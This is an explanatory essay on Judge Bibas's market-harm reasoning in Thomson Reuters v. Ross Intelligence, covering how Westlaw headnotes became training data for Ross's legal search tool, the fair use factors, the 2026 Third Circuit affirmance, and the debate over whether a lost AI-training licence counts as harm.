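# Judge Stephanos Bibas on market harm and the market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

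## The dispute between Westlaw and Ross, and the fair use test

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a United States copyright case about training an AI search tool for lawyers. Thomson Reuters, a media company, owns Westlaw, one of the largest platforms for legal research. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct start-up, trained a competing tool without permission on material that drew on the work of Westlaw's editors. Its main defence was fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without permission. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected that defence on February 11, 2025, in the first US ruling on fair use in AI copyright litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). The ruling rested largely on harm to the market for legal-research platforms and to a potential market for data to train legal AI.

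Bibas is an appeals judge on the Third Circuit, the federal court that hears appeals from Delaware. He handled this case as the trial judge in Delaware's federal district court, an arrangement called sitting by designation. The appeal therefore went to three of his Third Circuit colleagues, who affirmed his ruling on September 29, 2026.

### Headnotes and Ross's search tool

Anyone in the United States may copy a judicial opinion because no one holds copyright in its text. Westlaw's subscribers pay for opinions that editors have sorted and annotated. In the country's early days, few official reporters published court decisions, so private firms published them, including West Publishing, which is now part of Thomson Reuters.

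A headnote is a short summary, written by Westlaw's editors, of one point of law in an opinion. It appears above the opinion on the screen, and clicking it takes the reader to the passage it summarizes. Each headnote is also classified under the Key Number System, Westlaw's numerical index of legal topics, which readers can use to find other cases on the same point. According to Montgomery-Reeves's appeals opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the editors' guidelines limit headnotes to 800 characters where possible. A headnote generally follows the court's own language but must make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

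That last pair of instructions explains much of the litigation. A good headnote stays close to the wording of the judicial opinion, which nobody owns, so a text that resembles a headnote may simply resemble the opinion. The real headnotes in the case are under seal, so Bibas invented an example for his 2025 opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. He took a passage from *Feist* (1991), a Supreme Court decision on originality, in which the Court explained that an original work is one that the author created independently, rather than copied, and that has at least a minimal degree of creativity. His imaginary headnote drops the aside about copying and puts the rest into one sentence. His imaginary training question is the same sentence with "Does" in front and a question mark at the end.

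The parties also disputed whether headnotes are original enough for copyright. In his first opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Bibas thought the answer depended on how far each headnote overlapped with the judicial opinion it summarized, and he left the question to a jury. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and held that even a headnote quoting an opinion word for word meets the law's very low threshold for originality. He compared the editor to a sculptor, whose block of marble is not copyrightable but whose choice of what to cut away is creative. The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes are copyrightable.

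Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who entered an IBM competition in which teams used the company's Watson computer on a data problem in an industry of their choice. They wanted a program to answer legal questions without the keyword searches lawyers were used to, and they founded Ross to develop it. Ross's counsel told the Third Circuit at oral argument in 2026 that Ross built its search platform in 2015.

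A user typed a question in plain language, and Ross's tool searched about ten million judicial opinions and returned the passages that best answered it. The tool never showed the user a headnote. It was not generative AI, because it did not produce new text, images or other expression. Ross described its aim as a search engine that would "avoid human intermediated materials", meaning that lawyers would get the court's words without an editor's commentary. Ross also meant the tool to compete with Westlaw.

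### How headnotes became training data

Ross had ten million opinions to search, but it could not train its program on them alone. A program of this kind learns from examples that pair inputs with outputs, by finding the patterns that connect them. Ross needed legal questions matched to passages, with some indication of how well each passage answered the question, and a collection of opinions contains no such pairs.

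Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. The company does not let customers use Westlaw to develop a rival platform. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal-research company with access to Westlaw, to write the training material. LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global.

LegalEase produced roughly 25,000 Bulk Memos for Ross, by hand and, for a time, with the help of a bot that scraped text. Ross paid more than a million dollars for them, according to Thomson Reuters's account in the 2023 opinion. Each memo contained one question a lawyer might ask, followed by four to six passages quoted from judicial opinions. The drafters graded a passage "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if mostly, "topical" if somewhat, and "irrelevant" if not at all. Each memo had to include at least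 one passage of each grade.

LegalEase gave its lawyers a guide to creating questions from Westlaw headnotes, with instructions not to just copy and paste them. The drafters used thousands of headnotes this way because, according to evidence that Montgomery-Reeves quotes, they offered "an easy way" to frame questions. Most frequently, the answer graded "great" was the passage to which Westlaw had already linked the headnote. A memo of that kind therefore carried over both the editor's wording and the editor's judgment about which lines of the opinion the wording belonged to.

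Ross converted the memos into numerical data and ran them through a program it called a "Featurizer", which performed mathematical calculations on the text. The search tool then trained on the results. At a hearing, it was unclear how many memos Ross had used. Its counsel said that it had discarded some, but confirmed twice that 80% went to initial training and 20% to validation, or later checks on the trained system. Bibas relied on that confirmation and treated practically all of the memos as used.

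Thomson Reuters said the memo questions were essentially headnotes with question marks. Ross admitted that headnotes had "influence[d]" the questions but maintained that lawyers had drafted them. This disagreement mattered a good deal in the trial court, but on appeal Ross no longer contested that LegalEase and Morae had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did. It contested whether the law protected the headnotes and, if so, whether the copying was fair.

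### From 2,830 headnotes to 2,243

Thomson Reuters contended that all of the roughly 25,000 questions were copies. Bibas found infringement of 2,243 headnotes, a smaller number that reflects how the case reached him more than how much LegalEase copied.

To establish infringement, a copyright owner must prove that it holds a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the copy is substantially similar to the protected part of the work. Thomson Reuters sought summary judgment on these points, a ruling without trial that is available only when no material fact is in genuine dispute. It therefore chose headnotes about which Ross could dispute little, taking them from a report by Ross's expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross.

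The expert had paired each memo question with the headnote most like it, paired that headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion, and scored both similarities from one to five. In 2,830 instances, the question closely matched a headnote that was recent enough to be under copyright and was not a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. If a question resembles the headnote and the headnote does not much resemble the opinion, the drafter was probably working from the headnote.

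This did not persuade Bibas in 2023. He set aside 1,623 of the headnotes because Thomson Reuters had not named them when he ordered it to say precisely what Ross had copied. He left another 1,019 to a jury because Ross had evidence that the resemblance came from the opinions. Ross had raised no specific objection to the remaining 188. Bibas found those substantially similar to the memo questions, though a jury would still have had to decide whether copyright protected them.

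The second time, Bibas brought the 1,623 back in, because Ross had filed the expert's report on the same day that Thomson Reuters filed its list, so Thomson Reuters could not have used the report to draw up the list. The parties also disputed the size of the batch. The expert had placed 3,384 headnotes in it, but the parties disagreed about whether valid registrations still covered 554 of them. Bibas examined them all and left the registrations to a jury. He then compared each question with the headnote and the opinion, and granted summary judgment only where the question's language very closely tracked the headnote and did not track the opinion. He found 2,243 headnotes for which this was so obvious that no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

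The rest of the batch stayed in the case for trial, as did a separate group of 5,367 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had relied on the fact that Ross left this group off a list of headnotes that quote opinions closely, but Bibas thought the argument flawed because the omission did not show whether the memos had copied them. The 2,243 headnotes are thus the plainest examples. If each corresponds to one memo, those memos make up about 9% of the Bulk Memos, and a few of the headnotes could still be excluded if their copyrights turn out to have expired.

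### The four factors and the burden of proof

A finding of infringement does not end a case like this, because a defendant who has copied protected text may still escape liability if the copying was fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A court looks at whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
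2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a factual compilation.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was. A short extract can weigh heavily; in a case about President Ford's memoirs, some 300 words could count as the heart of the book.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for, or value of, the copyrighted work.

Judges weigh the four factors together rather than tallying them, and Bibas, following earlier decisions, gave the most weight to factors one and four. Because fair use mixes law with fact, it is not always clear whether a judge or a jury should decide it. In 2023 Bibas thought the disputed facts called for a jury on all the factors, including factor four. In 2025 he concluded that the facts no longer in dispute were enough for a judge to decide.

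Fair use is an affirmative defence, which means the defendant has to prove it to escape liability, whereas the copyright owner has to prove the infringement itself. This is awkward under factor four, which concerns harm to the owner's markets. The owner usually knows most about those markets, yet if there is little evidence of harm either way, the gap counts against the defendant. Ross therefore had to show that its copying would not damage Thomson Reuters's markets.

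Factor four covers the most familiar kind of market harm, lost sales of the original when customers buy the copier's product as a substitute. It also covers harm to derivative markets, which are markets for further works or uses that build on the original, such as a film based on a novel. Potential markets count as well as existing ones, so a novelist who has never sold film rights can still lose something if a studio films the book without permission.

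There has to be some limit on the potential markets that count, or a copyright owner could call any use a market. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court limited derivative markets to those that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". Under that wording, a market can count even if the owner has never sold a licence in it, but it must be of a kind that creators would ordinarily enter. Much of the later argument is about how to apply the phrase to AI training, where licensing was new when Ross commissioned its memos.

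Under factor four, the loss must come from the taking of protected expression, as Bibas noted in 2023. If a subscriber leaves Westlaw for a rival only because the rival is faster, Thomson Reuters loses money, but copyright doesn't protect against that loss. Since *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over copied computer code, courts assessing this factor also consider the copying's likely benefits to the public.

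### Timeline

- May 2020: Thomson Reuters sues Ross in federal court in Delaware.
- September 25, 2023: Bibas issues his first opinion and leaves fair use to a jury.
- August 2024: Bibas postpones the trial shortly before it is due to start and invites new motions for summary judgment.
- February 11, 2025: Bibas issues his second opinion, finding 2,243 headnotes infringed and rejecting fair use.
- 2025: Bibas certifies two questions for appeal before trial, on originality and on fair use. The Third Circuit accepts the appeal in a one-page order, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* recounts. Ross files its opening brief on September 22, calling its use "spectacularly transformative", in a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025).
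- June 11, 2026: A panel of three Third Circuit judges hears argument.
- September 29, 2026: The panel affirms Bibas's ruling.
- October 7, 2026: Ross asks for until November 3 to seek a rehearing before the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It later files the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

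## How Bibas found harm in two markets

In 2023 Bibas thought factor four was too uncertain to decide without a jury. In 2025 he called two markets "obvious" and held that Ross had failed to show that it would not harm them.

### The questions he left to a jury in 2023

Thomson Reuters claimed harm to three potential markets. In his 2023 opinion, Bibas reduced them to two, one for Westlaw as a research platform and one for its data. Thomson Reuters said it had lost ordinary licensing revenue for the data when Ross obtained Westlaw content through LegalEase. It also said that copying like Ross's would damage a growing market for AI training data, and it cited the price Ross had paid for the Bulk Memos as evidence that such a market might exist.

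Nobody disputed that Ross and Westlaw competed. Bibas nevertheless thought a jury could find that Ross's tool was not a market substitute for Westlaw, because Ross might have built "a brand-new research platform that serves a different purpose than Westlaw". He thought the use would be transformative if Ross's program had only studied language patterns so that it could find passages in opinions, but might not be if Ross had used the headnotes to replicate the editors' drafting. The parties disagreed about which description was right, so factor four could not be decided until a jury had considered factor one.

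Bibas also left open whether Thomson Reuters would use its data to train AI tools or sell headnotes as training data. Ross argued that Thomson Reuters had never taken part in a market for training data and never would.

The last open question was where the public interest lay. Ross's platform might give people cheaper access to the law, or it might give Thomson Reuters and similar companies less reason to write headnotes. Bibas called it "perilous" for a court to choose between protecting a creator and protecting a copier. He also doubted that assessing AI's benefits separately would be useful yet, because the traditional factors would probably reflect the value of any given system.

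### His answers in 2025

"In hindsight, those concerns are unpersuasive," Bibas wrote in 2025, and he disposed of them in under two pages.

Bibas started with the market for legal-research platforms. He said that, even with every fact taken in Ross's favour, Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". His only citation for this was the page of the record he had cited for the parties' agreement that they were competitors. In 2023 that agreement had not been enough for him, because he said competition alone did not show whether Ross's tool was a substitute.

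Bibas changed his view of market harm mostly because he changed his view of factor one. In 2023 he had relied on two cases, *Sega* and *Sony*, in which companies copied game software as a step towards making compatible products, and the courts found fair use. By 2025 he had decided that those cases did not apply, because they concerned computer code and the companies had to copy it to reach the unprotected ideas in it, whereas Ross could have written its own questions. He therefore ruled that Ross's use was not transformative. That removed his reason for doubting that Ross was a substitute, so he did not need new evidence about customers.

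He then turned to the market for "data to train legal AIs", which he treated as a potential derivative market. He quoted the *Campbell* test for such markets but did not explain why training data met it.

Much of the rest of Bibas's finding depended on Ross's burden of proof. He held that Ross had "not put forward enough facts" to show that the two markets did not exist and would not be affected. That is hard to prove, because to rule out harm to a potential market, a defendant has to show that something would not have happened. On appeal, Ross argued that Thomson Reuters bore the burden on factor four, according to Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), which cites decisions from two other appeals courts for the opposite rule.

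The parties also disputed whether Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to improve Westlaw's own search tool. A dispute like that can require a trial only if the answer could change the outcome. Bibas held that it could not, because an effect on a potential market was "enough" whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data itself. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't answer Ross's objection that Thomson Reuters would never sell the data. A company that trains its own tools on its data may have even more reason to keep the data from rivals.

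On public benefit, Bibas accepted that the public has an interest in access to the law, but said that judicial opinions are freely available and that the public "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". Copyright encourages people to build good research tools by letting them earn money from their work. He distinguished *Google v. Oracle*, where the copied code was valuable because programmers were already used to it. He said Ross could have created everything it needed, or hired LegalEase to create it, without infringing.

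The point about free opinions is weaker than the point about alternatives. Ross already had ten million opinions, and the benefit it claimed was a cheaper way to find the right passage among them. The point about alternatives is stronger because, if Ross could have offered the same tool without copying headnotes, the public did not need the copying to get it. Thomson Reuters told the appeals court that Ross had admitted it could have developed the analysis itself.

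### Evidence that Ross took customers from Westlaw

Bibas did not describe how the two companies competed, because both agreed that they did. Montgomery-Reeves gave more detail in the 2026 appeals opinion. Ross ran advertisements that compared its platform directly with Westlaw, at prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the platform would serve as a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

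Thomson Reuters's brief includes one of the advertisements, with the words "ROSS or Westlaw?" In it, Ross said that Westlaw had years-long contracts, complicated plans with extra charges, and thousands of search results to filter. Ross said that its own service had a monthly contract that customers could cancel at any time, full access from $69 a month, relevant cases at the top of the results, and a search tool that understood legal questions in plain language. It also offered a 14-day free trial. Andrew Arruda, a Ross founder, hoped that law firms would replace Westlaw with Ross.

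This is good evidence of what Ross was trying to do, but weaker evidence of how much harm it caused, because the public version of the brief redacts the testimony about customers who cancelled Westlaw. Even if few customers cancelled, Ross could still have lost. As Thomson Reuters pointed out, *Campbell* also requires courts to consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which here would mean every new research company training on headnotes without paying.

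The advertisement also shows that customers could leave for many reasons, including the price and the monthly contract. Only its claims about relevant results and plain-language questions concern the job for which Ross used the Bulk Memos. In 2025 Bibas did not return to his earlier point about the source of the loss, and his factor-four discussion does not separate the customers Ross won through the memos from those it would have won anyway.

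### How he weighed the factors

Bibas decided factors one and four for Thomson Reuters and factors two and three for Ross. On factor two, he thought the headnotes showed editorial judgment but much less creativity than a novel or a work of art. On factor three, he considered how much of the original Ross had made available to the public, which was none, because its users never received a headnote. He then said that factor two matters less than the others and factor four matters more, and rejected Ross's fair use defence.

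Bibas quoted *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court called factor four "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". In that case, the magazine *The Nation* had printed excerpts from President Ford's memoirs before they were published. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for the right to print excerpts first, then refused to pay the balance. The harm was unusually easy to see because the publisher could name the buyer and the lost payment.

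The law professor Matthew Sag thinks Bibas should not have repeated the phrase. Within hours of the ruling, Sag (2025) wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the absolute primacy of factor four was "obviously in error" in light of *Campbell*, *Google v. Oracle* and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. He reads these decisions to mean that the Court no longer ranks the factors in a fixed order.

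*Campbell* supports Sag best, because the Court told judges to weigh all the factors together in light of copyright's purposes and warned against bright-line rules. *Google* also supports him, because the Court began with factor two, the nature of the copied code, and let it influence the rest. *Warhol* helps him less, because only factor one was before the Court and the justices had no reason to compare it with factor four. The Court did not expressly withdraw the sentence from *Harper & Row* in any of the three decisions, but a judge who quotes it without qualification gives an incomplete account of the law.

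The error, if it was one, seems unlikely to have changed this result. Bibas had also cited a more moderate rule from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, under which factors one and four both weigh most heavily, and Ross had lost both. Ross had won the other two factors, but one of them, factor two, rarely affects the outcome of a fair use case. The ranking would matter much more to a defendant who won factor one and lost factor four.

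Sag's deeper criticism is that Bibas "confused the first factor with the fourth factor". Under factor one, Bibas held that the use was not transformative because Ross had taken the headnotes to help develop a competing research tool. Under factor four, he found harm to the platform market because Ross had meant to compete, so competition counted against Ross twice. Courts have allowed the copying behind search engines and plagiarism detectors, in cases Bibas did not discuss. Sag sees no obvious difference between that copying and what Ross did, except that Ross competed directly with the company whose work it used.

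Bibas's use of the same facts under factors one and four is defensible. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court linked the two factors, reasoning that a copier who uses a work for the same purpose as its owner is more likely to supplant it, so a judge who follows *Warhol* will often consider the same facts under both. Bibas also had reasons to weigh factor one against Ross that did not depend on competition, since Ross's use was commercial and the copying was not necessary to reach unprotected ideas. Sag thinks the necessity argument is "undercooked", because almost any copying can look necessary or optional depending on how broadly one describes the goal.

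Even so, purpose and effect are different. A start-up may copy a rival's work to build the same kind of product and never win a customer. Bibas largely inferred the effect from the purpose for the platform market, so the two factors are not independent reasons to rule against Ross.

### Headnotes or the platform

Whether Ross was a substitute depends partly on which product it is compared with. According to Thomson Reuters, Ross argued on appeal that the only relevant market was the one for headnotes. Ross said that it had not copied Westlaw.com, that no market existed for headnotes as "independent search tools", and that its own search engine was a "non-infringing work". A lawyer who wanted to read headnotes could not get them from Ross. On this view, Ross might take Westlaw's customers, but not by giving them anything Westlaw's editors had written.

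Thomson Reuters replied that Westlaw is the work it registered, and that it licenses headnotes by selling Westlaw subscriptions. It compared the case to *Napster*, in which users of a file-sharing service copied individual songs and the court looked at the effect on CD sales. It also accused Ross of changing the unit of analysis to suit its argument. Ross had wanted the court to compare the headnotes it took with all the headnotes on Westlaw under factor three, which makes the taking look small, but to leave Westlaw out of the analysis under factor four.

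The *Napster* comparison supports only part of the argument. It is a good reason to look at the product an owner makes money from, even if the defendant copied only pieces of it. But Napster's users had less need for the CD because they received its songs, whereas Ross's users received judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters answered that this difference didn't matter because Ross had built its platform on infringing content. It contrasted Ross, which wanted lawyers to drop Westlaw, with Google Books, a search service whose short snippets can lead readers to buy the book.

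Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), a group of law professors, supported Thomson Reuters on this point in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*. They argued that the relevant market is legal-research platforms and that courts should look at how a copier ultimately uses its product. They relied again on *Warhol*. Andy Warhol had copied a photograph of the musician Prince to make a work of art, but the Supreme Court looked at the Warhol Foundation's later licensing of the print to a magazine for an article about Prince. Photographers license photographs for the same purpose. In the same way, the professors said, Westlaw's headnotes and Ross's finished tool both help researchers find the relevant parts of opinions. Ross's counsel came close to accepting this at oral argument, conceding that the two products are the same to a user "at some level", according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's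 *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

The analogy is limited because anyone looking at Warhol's print could see the copied photograph in it. It shows that Ross and Westlaw had a similar purpose, but doesn't settle whether a product that contains none of the original's expression can be a substitute for it in the sense that matters under copyright law.

Bibas called the platform market obvious without directly saying whether the original work was a single headnote or the whole compilation. His opinions point both ways. In 2025 he held that the headnotes are protected both individually and as a compilation, and he counted infringement headnote by headnote. The platform is the natural market for the compilation, but a single headnote has hardly any market of its own, since nobody subscribes to Westlaw for one sentence.

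Thomson Reuters has the better argument about where to look for harm, because customers pay for headnotes through subscriptions and a loss of value would appear there. Ross's stronger point is about what caused the loss. Both can be right, since a court that accepts the platform as the market still has to decide whether the copying caused customers to leave.

### Whether substitution alone would have been enough

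Bibas found harm in both markets and never said how he would have ruled if there had been harm in only one. When he called the effect on a potential training-data market "enough", he was answering the dispute about Thomson Reuters's own use of its data. But the sentence can also mean that harm to the training-data market alone would have decided factor four.

Harm in the platform market would probably have been enough on its own too, since Ross had the burden of proof and admitted that it competed with Westlaw. Ross's best reply draws on Bibas's own answer on public benefit, that Ross could have commissioned equivalent memos without using the headnotes. A Ross that did so would also have competed with Westlaw and taken many of the same customers. On that view, the copying cost Thomson Reuters only the sales that Ross made because copying saved it time and money or improved its tool. Ross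 would have needed evidence for this, such as a comparison with a version of the tool trained on independently written questions, and Bibas mentions none. The Third Circuit also put direct competition at the centre of its reasons for affirming.

The training-data market matters more outside this case. Because AI technology was changing quickly, Bibas noted under factor one that "only non-generative AI is before me today". He did not say what difference generative AI would make, and Sag found the distinction murky. The copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use*, pointed out that Ross trained on a narrow set of memos rather than billions of works, and that its tool competed directly with the source of its data. He added that substitution is far more complicated in the generative AI cases. Aistars and colleagues also stressed that Ross's tool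 had a single use. Sag thought the ruling might help generative AI companies, since most do not compete so directly with the authors whose work they copy.

That prediction holds only for the part of the ruling about the platform market. A novelist may struggle to show that readers use a chatbot in place of a particular novel, but can still argue that the developer should have paid for a licence to train on it. According to JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*, Bibas's willingness to assume a potential market for training data could matter in generative AI cases, even though the facts differ. This part of the opinion is also the most open to the circularity objection, which is that a lost licence fee counts as harm only if one already assumes that the use needed a licence.

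## Whether a lost licence for AI training should count as harm

### A hypothetical example with two losses

A hypothetical example illustrates the circularity objection. A law firm cancels a $10,000 Westlaw subscription and buys Ross instead, because training on headnotes has made Ross's tool good enough to replace Westlaw. Ross trained on those headnotes without a licence, for which Thomson Reuters would have charged $50,000.

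Thomson Reuters has lost a paying customer and $10,000, whether or not Ross needed permission to train its AI. A judge can see that loss in the company's accounts, but may still have to decide whether copyright protects against losses of that kind.

Whether the $50,000 counts as a loss depends on the law. If Ross needed a licence, Thomson Reuters is $50,000 short of what it should have received. If the training was fair use, Ross owed nothing, and the missing fee is no more a loss than the fee a novelist doesn't get when a reviewer quotes a line. The total harm is therefore either $60,000 or $10,000. The judge cannot tell which without first deciding whether the use was fair, which is the question factor four is supposed to help answer.

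The problem predates AI. Everyone who claims fair use has used something without paying for it, so every owner can point to an unpaid fee. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit, made this point in an amicus brief (one filed by someone outside the case) supporting Ross. It quoted a copyright treatise's point that an owner always loses a potential market if that market is defined as the theoretical one for licensing the disputed use.

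If judges counted the lost licence fee as harm, copyright owners would win factor four every time, and whoever wins factor four usually wins the case. The Phoenix Center (2025), a research organisation that supported Thomson Reuters, cites law professor Barton Beebe's study of about three decades of fair use decisions. The outcome conflicted with factor four in only 2.7% of those decisions. Some of that agreement may come from judges who reach a result first and fit factor four to it.

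Aistars and colleagues, 15 copyright scholars who support Thomson Reuters, accept part of the objection. Their brief, filed on November 26, 2025, agrees that the defendant's own unpaid fee is not enough to show harm. The two sides disagree about what else an owner has to show.

### The case for counting the licence

Because factor four covers potential markets, Thomson Reuters did not need to have sold a training licence already. The usual limit on such markets comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals and kept them for their research. Publishers sold few single articles, but they had set up a clearing house where companies could pay for permission to photocopy articles. The court ruled against Texaco and counted the lost fees as harm, but it limited such harm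 to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

This test partly avoids the circularity because it depends on what people other than the defendant do. If companies like Texaco ordinarily pay for photocopies, the owner did not invent the fee for the lawsuit.

Aistars and colleagues rely on two later cases from the same court. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a television programme used an artwork by Faith Ringgold as set decoration. Ringgold had turned down a request to license her work for that purpose, and the court accepted the request as evidence of a market. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a monitoring service sold clients access to clips of Fox's broadcasts. The court reasoned that since customers were willing to pay TVEyes, TVEyes should be willing to pay Fox.

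Thomson Reuters made a similar argument, relying on *TVEyes*. It said the Bulk Memos were derivatives of its headnotes, and that Ross's payment to LegalEase proved such material had a market. The Phoenix Center added that Ross had tried to get the headnotes from Thomson Reuters, so Ross could hardly deny there was a market for them.

Both facts prove less than they seem to. A million dollars for 25,000 memos is $40 each, which also covered the drafters' work. The payment shows that legal training data has buyers, but not what anyone would pay for a licence to use a headnote.

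Accounts of Ross's request also differ. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, whose brief was signed by both Writers Guilds, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Yelp, said that Ross sought a licence for AI training. Thomson Reuters itself told the court that Ross had asked for a Westlaw subscription. A start-up that asks for a subscription wants access to the material behind the paywall, and may not believe it needs separate permission to train AI on it.

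The Coalition's better argument is that no rational developer would pay for training rights if a competitor could be refused a licence, copy the work anyway and still claim fair use. Thomson Reuters made a similar argument about widespread copying.

This moves the loss from Ross to the next developer, but the argument is still partly circular. Suppose Ross wins, and a second company that would have paid Thomson Reuters $50,000 for a licence decides it doesn't need one. Thomson Reuters was entitled to that money only if training required a licence. Some revenue would survive, since developers also pay for things other than permission, such as access to private files and regular updates.

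Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had reduced the value of Westlaw's content, even without taking a sale, by ending Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of it. The company had trained its own search tools on the content and kept it from competitors. The argument has some force because it requires no buyer for headnotes and because section 107 mentions value as well as markets. But Thomson Reuters had a legal right to exclusivity only if it could forbid others to train on the content. The commercial advantage it lost would appear mostly as lost customers, which is the same $10,000 loss.

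The Phoenix Center argues that if a work can earn revenues R₁, R₂ and R₃ in three markets, its value is V = R₁ + R₂ + R₃, and unpaid use in any of the three reduces V. The arithmetic is correct but does not show which markets belong in the sum. Fees from reviewers and parodists would also increase V, but courts leave them out.

Owners also have some support from the US Copyright Office, which issued a pre-publication report on generative AI training on May 9, 2025. By the Coalition's account, the Office described licensing as an appropriate and emerging response to training and wanted courts to take the availability of licences seriously under factor four. The Office also wrote that "compiling a dataset or training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", and that fair use also depends on the overall use. On that approach, Ross could not treat training as separate from building a rival to Westlaw.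 However, the report does not bind judges, and it concerns generative AI, while Ross's tool was not generative.

### The case against counting it

Ross's supporters rely most on *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), another Second Circuit case. A publisher reproduced concert posters at a reduced size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, after it and the posters' owner failed to agree on a fee. The owner claimed the lost fee as market harm. The court held that the use was transformative, and that an owner cannot take over a market for transformative uses by offering to license them. The publisher's willingness to pay did not change that, which weakens any argument against Ross based on its attempt to buy access.

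The rule developed from *Campbell*, a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court said criticism has no protected derivative market, because creators seldom license mockery of their own work. An owner who controlled that market could silence critics.

That reason applies less well to AI training. A publisher that refuses to license headnotes isn't suppressing criticism, though it may be suppressing a competitor, and many owners do license their work for training. Authors Alliance defends the wider rule for a different reason. Some of its members use computers to analyse large collections of text, and it fears that without the rule, owners could monopolise "entire fields of scholarship and technological innovation".

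The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a technology policy nonprofit, argued that a training licence should not count as a market. Copyright protects expression but not methods, and in the Foundation's view a licence to train only regulates a developer's internal method. It gave the example of a two-engineer start-up that has to seek dozens of permissions on incompatible terms and probably gives up, while an established company with a licensing department continues.

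*Texaco* is a problem for this argument, because Texaco's scientists also kept their photocopies for internal research and published none of them, yet the publishers' lost fees counted as harm. A more promising distinction is that the scientists read the articles, whereas Ross's program performed calculations on text derived from headnotes, and its users never saw the headnotes. The Phoenix Center replied that training depends on the quality of the writing, so a developer pays for the same expressive achievement that readers value. That is plausible for a novel but only partly right for headnotes, because Ross also wanted the link between a point of law and a passage.

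The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group that filed jointly with library associations and others, argued that headnotes are so factual that factor two should decide the case. It compared a famous passage from *New York Times v. Sullivan* with Westlaw's headnote, which changed only four words. The Foundation did not address the training-data market, but its argument affects how much of a lost fee should count. If a headnote is almost entirely the judge's language, most of the hypothetical $50,000 would be payment for words that Thomson Reuters doesn't own. But the Foundation did not know whether its example was among the 2,243 headnotes in the appeal, and Bibas had limited that group to headnotes whose wording differed from the opinions.

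### Whether the use must first be non-transformative

Under *Bill Graham Archives*, a judge would decide factor one before counting any licence fee. The $50,000 could then count only if the use was not transformative and the market also passed the *Texaco* test. This avoids the circularity because the judge can assess the purpose of the use without first deciding whether it was fair. Bibas's finding is consistent with this approach, since he had already held that Ross's use was not transformative, but he did not give that as his reason for counting the training-data market.

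Under this approach, whoever wins factor one also gets an advantage under factor four, so a mistake about purpose affects both factors. The approach also fits badly with *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court treated transformativeness as a matter of degree.

*TVEyes* suggests a less rigid rule. The Second Circuit found the monitoring service modestly transformative but still counted Fox's lost licensing revenue. Judge Vince Chhabria took the stricter view in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) and excluded lost fees for transformative uses altogether. It seems better to give an unpaid fee less weight the further the use is from the work's original purpose. The lost fee would then count heavily against Ross, because its tool did much the same job as Westlaw, but less against a developer that trained a medical model on headnotes.

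### What training-data deals show about headnotes

Thomson Reuters offered five kinds of evidence for a market in headnotes as training data:

- its AI expert's evidence about markets for other training content
- an admission by Ross's market expert, which the public version of the brief redacts
- its own use of Westlaw's content to train search tools
- the existence of other legal-research companies that use AI and might want the content
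- Ross's own recognition that other companies would want it

This is reasonable evidence of demand, but the public version describes no sale of headnotes for training. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Thomson Reuters admitted during pretrial discovery that it had never taken steps to sell Westlaw content as AI training data.

Other owners do sell such data. Aistars and colleagues cite a deal under which Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and report that the academic publisher Wiley earned $40 million from AI licensing in its 2025 financial year. The Phoenix Center lists the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Shutterstock and Thomson Reuters itself among the companies with training agreements. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use* that Bibas was right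 to call the market obvious because the number of deals is growing.

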